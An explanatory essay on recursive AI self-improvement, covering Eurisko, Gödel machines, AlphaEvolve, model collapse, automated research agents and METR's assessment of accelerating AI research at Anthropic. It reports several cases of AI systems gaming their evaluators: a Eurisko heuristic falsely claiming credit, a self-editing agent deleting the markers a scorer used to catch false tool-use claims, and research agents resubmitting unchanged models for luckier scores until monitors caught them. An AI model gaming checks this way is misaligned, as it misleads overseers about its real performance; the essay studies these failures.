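Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started with a program called AM, which looked for new mathematical concepts. AM followed heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, and made new concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code. It found prime numbers this way. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. As AM moved into new fields, its original heuristics fit them less and less well, and it could not discover better ones.

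Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. *EURISKO* (1983) explains why his first attempt failed. A small change to a mathematical concept written in LISP often produced another sensible concept, because LISP itself has mathematical roots, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless or harmful rule. Lenat therefore designed a language that divides each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, so that changing one slot usually leaves a rule that makes sense. For example, a rule that advised splitting any list of tasks more than four times the average length would still be reasonable if "four" were changed to "ten".

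Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) attributed both programs' success to this close fit between the language and the subject. If this is right, much of Eurisko's power came from a language that Lenat had spent years designing.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. The program designed ships, simulated battles, analysed the results and adjusted the fleet, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. It found that a fleet could never be completely defeated if it included a small, unarmoured ship too agile for the enemy's weapons to hit. Eurisko won a tournament. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an article on the AI Alignment Forum, report that the organisers changed the rules a week before the next one and Eurisko won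 again with a new fleet.

Lenat used simulated battles to evaluate the fleets and judged the heuristics himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he removed the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. His supervision mattered because Eurisko's own ratings were easy to exploit. One heuristic listed itself as the creator of other, useful heuristics, so Eurisko used it more often although it had contributed nothing.

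Lenat also deliberately let Eurisko edit the code that chose its topics, tasks and heuristics. This code was the part most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but he wrote that the edits had "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Getting good at designing fleets did not improve this knowledge. People also had to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every field. A faster computer would have run more battles but not supplied this knowledge.

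In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) doubts a common conclusion drawn from AM, Eurisko and similar programs, that no machine can improve itself without limit. People who accept this conclusion call the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall objects that the record covers only the particular programs people had tried. Hall's examples of continued improvement are evolution, which builds on its earlier results and did not stop at single-celled life, and the scientific community, which has kept learning for centuries although each scientist has limits. Both had an evaluator that nobody needed to program, since organisms survive or die and experiments can contradict a theory.

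### From proofs to tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that could rewrite any part of itself without Eurisko's bugs, because it would first prove that the change was worth making. His Gödel machine works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and the reward it is supposed to collect.
2. While it acts, it also searches systematically through possible proofs.
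3. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the old one and searching further.
4. When it finds such a proof, it switches. The new program may contain a better way of searching for proofs.

The third step rules out a change that is only better than making no change, because the machine must also compare it with waiting for something better. The fourth step allows recursion, because the machine can improve its method of improvement too. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in a realistic setting, so no gains have been measured.

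One obstacle is that useful changes can rarely be proved useful. A programmer might prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps, but not that a new way of training language models will work better on next year's problems. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to ignore some real improvements however long it searched. It could also prove that a harmful change is beneficial if its axioms describe the environment wrongly.

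The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, used tests instead of proofs. It edited the code of a coding agent, which included the tools, instructions and working procedure around a language model, but left the model unchanged. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it propose a change to its own code based on tasks the agent had failed. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it still worked. The archive let the system return to older versions whose descendants might turn out better.

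| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: repairing faults in real software | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot: exercises in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for writing several solutions and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved less, which suggests that the edited agents had become better at editing agents. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything Eurisko did.

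The process still had limits. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, benchmark scores decided which agents survived, and parts of the search procedure never changed. Every version relied on a fixed language model, and better tools can only help such a model so much. The evaluator could also be exploited, as Eurisko's had been. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

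### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs that people give it. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. Google's Gemini language models propose edits, the evaluator runs the results, and the best versions become examples for the next proposals. Google reported these savings in its own computing:

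| What AlphaEvolve changed | What judged the change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | A simulator of past workloads, then results in use | Recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Running time on Google's chips | The routine ran 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1% |

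AlphaEvolve, in the second row, runs on Gemini models and sped up the training of Gemini models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

The loop is weak, however. If a 23 per cent speed-up in one routine saves 1 per cent of training time, the routine took up only about a twentieth of that time, and even reducing its running time to zero would shorten training by only about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 70 savings of 1 per cent, and each requires an engineer to find another program worth improving and a way to score it. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, using the saved 1 per cent for more training would reduce the avoidable part of a model's loss by less than 0.2 per cent.

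Many small improvements can still add up, especially if they come quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that accelerating growth in finite systems usually slows and levels off, but that nobody knows at what point this will happen for AI research.

### Why self-improvement needs an evaluator

Most changes to a working program make it worse, as Lenat found when he altered heuristics at random. Suppose one proposed change in 50 improves a system by 1 per cent, and each of the others makes it 1 per cent worse. The table shows the result after 1,000 proposals.

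| Evaluator | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 22% better |
| Accepts one bad change in 20 | 20 | 49 | 25% worse |
| None, so the system adopts everything | 20 | 980 | Almost nothing left of its ability |

With these numbers, there are so many bad changes that an evaluator catching 95 per cent of them would still let too many through. Extra processing makes this worse, because a faster system would get through its thousand proposals and ruin itself sooner.

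An evaluator is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a moment, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. When there is such a gap, a system can generate thousands of attempts and learn from the correct ones, as reasoning models did in mathematics and programming. A research proposal is different because judging whether it deserves five years of work may be as hard as writing it. If so, generating ten thousand more proposals would not give the system a better way to choose among them.

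Chen, Wang and Qu rank the evaluators in their survey by reliability:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Works only on claims that someone can state formally |
| Running the result | A test suite or benchmark | A program can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | Another language model | Makes mistakes that a system can learn to exploit |
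| The model's own signals | Its confidence, or agreement among its answers | Shares the model's errors |

They find that systems with evaluators higher in this ranking have shown stronger self-improvement, and they place AlphaEvolve in the top two rows. They call this relationship a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Tasks with proof checkers or test suites are also more precisely defined than tasks without them, so the evaluator may not be the only cause of the stronger self-improvement.

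Some studies support the pattern more directly. In one, language models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models ended up mostly rephrasing themselves. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress. Another study found that rewarding a model for confidence reinforces the mistakes it makes with the most confidence. In one exception to the pattern, a model became better at programming by training on its own unchecked code, though nobody knows how far that can go.

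### Training on a model's own output

Unchecked training can also do lasting damage. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that models degrade when each new one trains on text written by the previous one, an effect they call model collapse. In one test, they gave a small language model the start of a passage about medieval architecture. By the ninth generation, the model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

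When each model trains on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each model trains on a sample of a thousand sentences. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fact. A model trained without the fact will probably never produce it, so later models can't recover it. Errors also build up, because each model trains on the previous one's mistakes.

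Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation. In another paper from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They compared replacing the data each time with adding the new output to everything collected so far, including the original human data. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large by the tenth. When the data accumulate, the error grows as

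1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

with one term for each generation. This sum is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with small language models and image models gave similar results.

Collapse is therefore avoidable, and developers don't have to delete the human text they already have. But in the simple model, the system does not improve, because the error never falls below its starting value, however many generations of output the system processes. Chen, Wang and Qu add that nobody has worked out the minimum amount of outside data needed to keep a more complicated loop stable.

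A theorem from information theory explains part of this limit. Let X be something in the outside world, Y the data a system has collected about it and Z whatever the system calculates from Y. The data-processing inequality says

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds whenever Z depends on X only through Y. For example, an astronomer with one blurred photograph of a planet can sharpen it, enlarge it or process it with any program. The result cannot contain more information about the planet than the photograph and the astronomer's other knowledge already did, so getting more requires another observation.

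Processing can still be useful under the theorem, because having information is different from being able to use it. The product of two primes contains all the information about its factors, but someone who needs the factors still has to calculate them. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero could become stronger than any person without data from outside the game. Much of the evidence for Newton's law of gravitation existed before he was born. A system might therefore improve a great deal using existing data, but the theorem does not show how much.

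An evaluator can give a system information that it could not get by thinking. When AlphaEvolve timed a routine on a real chip, it gained information about that chip. A pass-or-fail result from an experiment supplies at most one bit about the world, but it may be a bit that no amount of calculation would have provided. A proof checker supplies no outside information, but it helps a system find out what its axioms imply.

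### Automated researchers with benchmarks to aim at

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents much broader research tasks than AlphaEvolve's. Both experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only one had a reliable evaluator.

In that experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying harmful requests that someone had disguised. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

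1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a shared list of the results so far.
2. It chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any result.
3. Automated monitors check the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

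The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. With three benchmarks, the overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. This discourages agents from improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The evaluator also rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

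The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did not eliminate the failures. In two tests on models that give in to users, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

The quality of the evaluator mattered here too. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. More training data did not raise scores. Scores appeared to fall without the survey of earlier research, and also when the agents could not read one another's results, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran each of these tests only once.

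They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could see their results and try again, while the people could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.

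Those 150 attempts were possible because each training run took only half an hour. If each had taken a week, five agents working in parallel would have needed about seven months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this to slow work on failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's score for good behaviour to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. So a model can help to train a stronger one, at least on problems that people already know how to measure. But this isn't recursive self-improvement, because the agents were making models better behaved while keeping their abilities about the same, and deceiving people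 less often doesn't by itself make a model better at designing the next training method.

Many research problems have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then be wrongly confident that a new model was safe, even if no agent had tried to mislead them.

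### Automated researchers without a benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research of this kind, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 to run Claude, a separate budget for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

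The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unsupported conclusions and the unclear writing.

Both agents ran into trouble early. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and decided to write a paper arguing that no such method would work. It had 110 hours left then, but never changed direction again. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that every possible method would fail.

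AI reviewers repeatedly gave the agents feedback on their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between generating and checking research, since the AI reviewers recognised weak papers that the agents could not fix. But both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

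Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use what was left. They used most of the available time, but mainly to refine approaches they had already chosen. They could have paid for larger experiments or started again with a new idea. A lack of processing therefore doesn't seem to have held them back, and doubling their budget would be unlikely to help. They lacked the judgement to recognise that an experiment was too small, that an approach had failed, or that the paper wasn't good enough.

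This argument applies only to the budget for running the agents. In earlier trials without extended reasoning, the same model produced worse papers, so more computation per decision helped. A model with more training compute or better training might also have better judgement. The original authors had spent months on their questions and used far more computing time for experiments than the agents did, although they had helped set the agents' budgets and thought them sufficient.

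In a repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test its best candidate on a larger scale. It ran short of processing largely because it had managed its budget badly. Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had made no novel contribution either.

Two projects give very little evidence of how often agents would fail at such work. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators estimated the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 per cent. If that was the true chance for each paper, and the two results were independent, both papers would fail about half the time. Even if agents succeeded on three such questions out of four, two independent attempts would both fail about one time in 16.

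The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These possible sources of bias don't make the papers good, and the randomness of conference reviewing can't easily explain such low scores. The results cover only agents from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

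The two experiments also don't isolate the effect of the evaluator, even though they used the same model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents only had to improve a score, while the other experiment's agents had to write a paper that would satisfy experts at a leading conference. Nobody put the first group's short papers to that test, and most of their methods closely followed existing research. For the problem of models that give in to users, 98 per cent of the methods were versions of one known technique. A fairer comparison would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a benchmark and once without, and have the same experts judge both results.

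## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: whether AI-assisted research speeds itself up

The agents whose papers the reviewers rejected worked alone. Researchers at AI companies use such agents every day, but choose the problems themselves and discard bad results. AI can speed up research this way long before it can do research unaided. If faster research leads to better models, and those models speed up research again, progress might keep accelerating with people still involved. Anthropic is the best place to look for this effect because it let an outside group examine its internal data in 2026.

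### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues model the process as a loop in which research improves algorithmic efficiency, which makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute.

They measure each step by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1 per cent change in an input, with the other inputs unchanged. If a bakery takes on 1 per cent more bakers and makes 0.6 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.6. AI progress accelerates by itself if

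r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research: how many per cent algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. It is low if ideas quickly get harder to find.
- e is how many per cent research effort grows when AI capability grows by 1 per cent.
- c is how many per cent capability grows when algorithmic efficiency grows by 1 per cent.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, so r is 1, and suppose c is 2. If e is 0.3, the product is 0.6, and a doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, or 1.52. The next doubling needs twice the work, so it takes 2/1.52, or 1.32, times as long. If e is 0.7, the product is 1.4, research effort grows by a factor of 2.64, and the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long.

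| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed, product 0.6 | Months needed, product 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 9.1 |
| Third | 21 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 28 | 5.2 |

Staff and compute stay the same in both examples. AI helps with the research in both, but in the left-hand column it doesn't help enough to offset the work's growing difficulty. If the product stayed at 1.4 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months. That can't happen, so at least one of the three numbers would eventually have to fall. Cunningham and colleagues accept that an acceleration may be temporary.

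### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r and c from existing data and calculated how large e would have to be:

1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did staff and experiment compute, so r is about 1.
2. Across the models that Epoch AI tracks, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same.
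3. With r at 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles. It must therefore double for every 4.5 ECI points, which means growing by about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. The Decoder reported that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas the threshold rate would have made research about ten times as productive over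 the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Research effort should also rise by less than researchers' own productivity, because experiments take compute as well.

They conclude that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could have contributed more per point than the early ones.

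The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table below repeats the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
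| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running coding models for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but such growth adds to research effort. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency only tripled, the return to research would be lower and the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent.

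### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers.

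METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The assessment isn't fully independent of the economic model above, because Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, work at METR.

METR measured progress by the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

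| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure matters because a company's own past may be a poor baseline. If Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, its earlier progress was faster than it looks and the acceleration is smaller than it looks. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with those rivals misleading.

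Much of the case for a lasting change also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three such models, which had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

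A one-time jump and a lasting speedup can produce the same yearly average. A company that normally gains 10 points a year, and gains 9 more in a single jump, makes 1.9 times its usual progress that year, but would gain only 10 points the next. Scores from after the jump help distinguish the two, and adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The AECI covers tasks with clear answers, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. Developers can train models on automatically graded problems more easily than on vague ones, so a faster rise in scores could overstate progress in other work. Even a narrow acceleration could sustain itself, because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at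 AI research. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might later spread, for example if an AI system discovered a method of learning from much less data.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR published its main conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points that METR found difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

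Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

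*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version that METR read. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but with the estimate redacted, few readers would have guessed how close to 2 it was.

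The number matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

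### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute still mattered. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and steady growth produces steady progress, not an acceleration. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, growth of 4.5 times a year adds about 10 points a year. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 more, for a total of 17. If training compute had stopped growing, Anthropic would have lost more than half of its usual progress.

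By the same figures, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 32 points a year. If training compute still contributes 10 of those points, better methods must now contribute 22 instead of 7, so they are advancing about three times as fast as before. On this scale, algorithmic efficiency would be growing about 31-fold a year. That is high but within the range of published estimates, which go up to 60-fold. These rates are for the industry, and Anthropic's own could differ.

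METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Simply subtracting that share would leave Anthropic progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration. METR thinks other causes were more important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

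Such estimates are unreliable. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had found that people have trouble estimating how much AI helps them. The Slack polls are open to similar objections.

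Even if the estimates were right, a company with researchers who work 12 times as fast would not progress 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show why:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Researchers have ideas and write the code to test them, while research and development (R&D) compute, used here mainly for experiments, runs the tests. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The table applies the formula, assuming that R&D compute stays on its usual path and training compute still contributes 10 points a year.

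| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of software progress | Overall pace on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |

By this calculation, the employees' estimates and METR's measured pace are roughly compatible. Cotra inferred from the METR report that AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, which would mean an overall pace of about 2.1. But this agreement is weak support, because one figure comes from a poll and the other has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

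Tadepalli disputes how much of the gain came from AI. If AI made researchers more productive, he argues, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more R&D compute so that researchers could test their extra ideas. If labour and R&D compute both grew by a factor of 3.1 beyond their usual path, software would advance 3.1 times as fast without researchers having to become eight times as productive. In that case, labour would account for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80 per cent gives AI a 44 per cent share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. He adds that the result does not depend on this formula, and takes it as an argument for regulations restricting R&D compute.

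The objection is a good one, but its strength depends on how much Anthropic's R&D compute grew. The old pace already reflected the usual growth in compute, so only faster growth could have caused an acceleration. The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because its models had become so useful, the gain could be partly due to AI even though it required the chips. METR concluded that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute used for experiments and AI agents still could have.

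### Whether the gains will compound

A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. By definition, self-sustaining progress must keep getting faster with no growth in outside inputs. The industry's staff, experiment compute and training compute were all growing quickly, so a feedback loop well below the threshold could have doubled the pace.

The next table shows an example based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimates. In the right-hand column, each ECI point raises research effort by 7.3 per cent, about half the threshold.

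| Yearly change | AI adds nothing to research | AI adds 7.3% per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Research effort from staff and experiment compute | 3 times | 3 times |
| Further growth in research effort from better AI | None | 10 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 31 times |
| ECI points gained | 17 | 32 |

Better models speed up research, which leads to better models, but each round of feedback adds less than half as much as the one before, so the pace of progress rises until it levels off at 32 points a year. Progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing. METR's main result therefore fits a strong feedback loop that cannot sustain itself at least as well as it fits a self-sustaining one.

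A better test would measure how much the newest model added to research per ECI point. By the employees' estimates, their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour increases research effort by 46 per cent. That increase would meet the threshold only if the newer model scored less than about 2.5 points above Mythos 5. At 32 points a year, Anthropic would gain 2.5 points in about a month, but the two sets of estimates were a few months apart. So the increase probably doesn't meet the threshold, even based on these optimistic self-reports.

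Commentators disagree about how far the loop is from the threshold. Cotra thinks the gains may already be starting to compound. Before METR published its assessment, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15 per cent is 1.7 times 9 per cent. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction in the research process to hold the loop back.

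METR's findings count against the largest of these gaps because they suggest that AI was already contributing a great deal inside Anthropic. thezvi reports that Greenblatt, who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a forecast can underestimate how strong the feedback is now without underestimating how long it will keep growing. Lambert expects friction, which is hard to test with a single year of data because it might appear only after the easier parts of the work have become fast.

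Better models also bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for the compute and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this financial feedback as a separate set of loops and show that it could produce acceleration even if algorithms improved slowly. It is slower than the research loop because chips and data centres take time to build, and it depends on suppliers, power and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

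### What could slow the loop

METR looked at limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this result, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries METR's summary in German.

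Experiment compute is the most disputed limit. If agents can write a thousand new training methods a day but the company can test only ten, the other 990 are of little use. A laboratory can partly compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones or stopping failures early. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows and experiment compute stays the same, using Greenblatt's starting weight of 0.55 for labour.

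| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.8 times | 35 times |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 times | 13 times |
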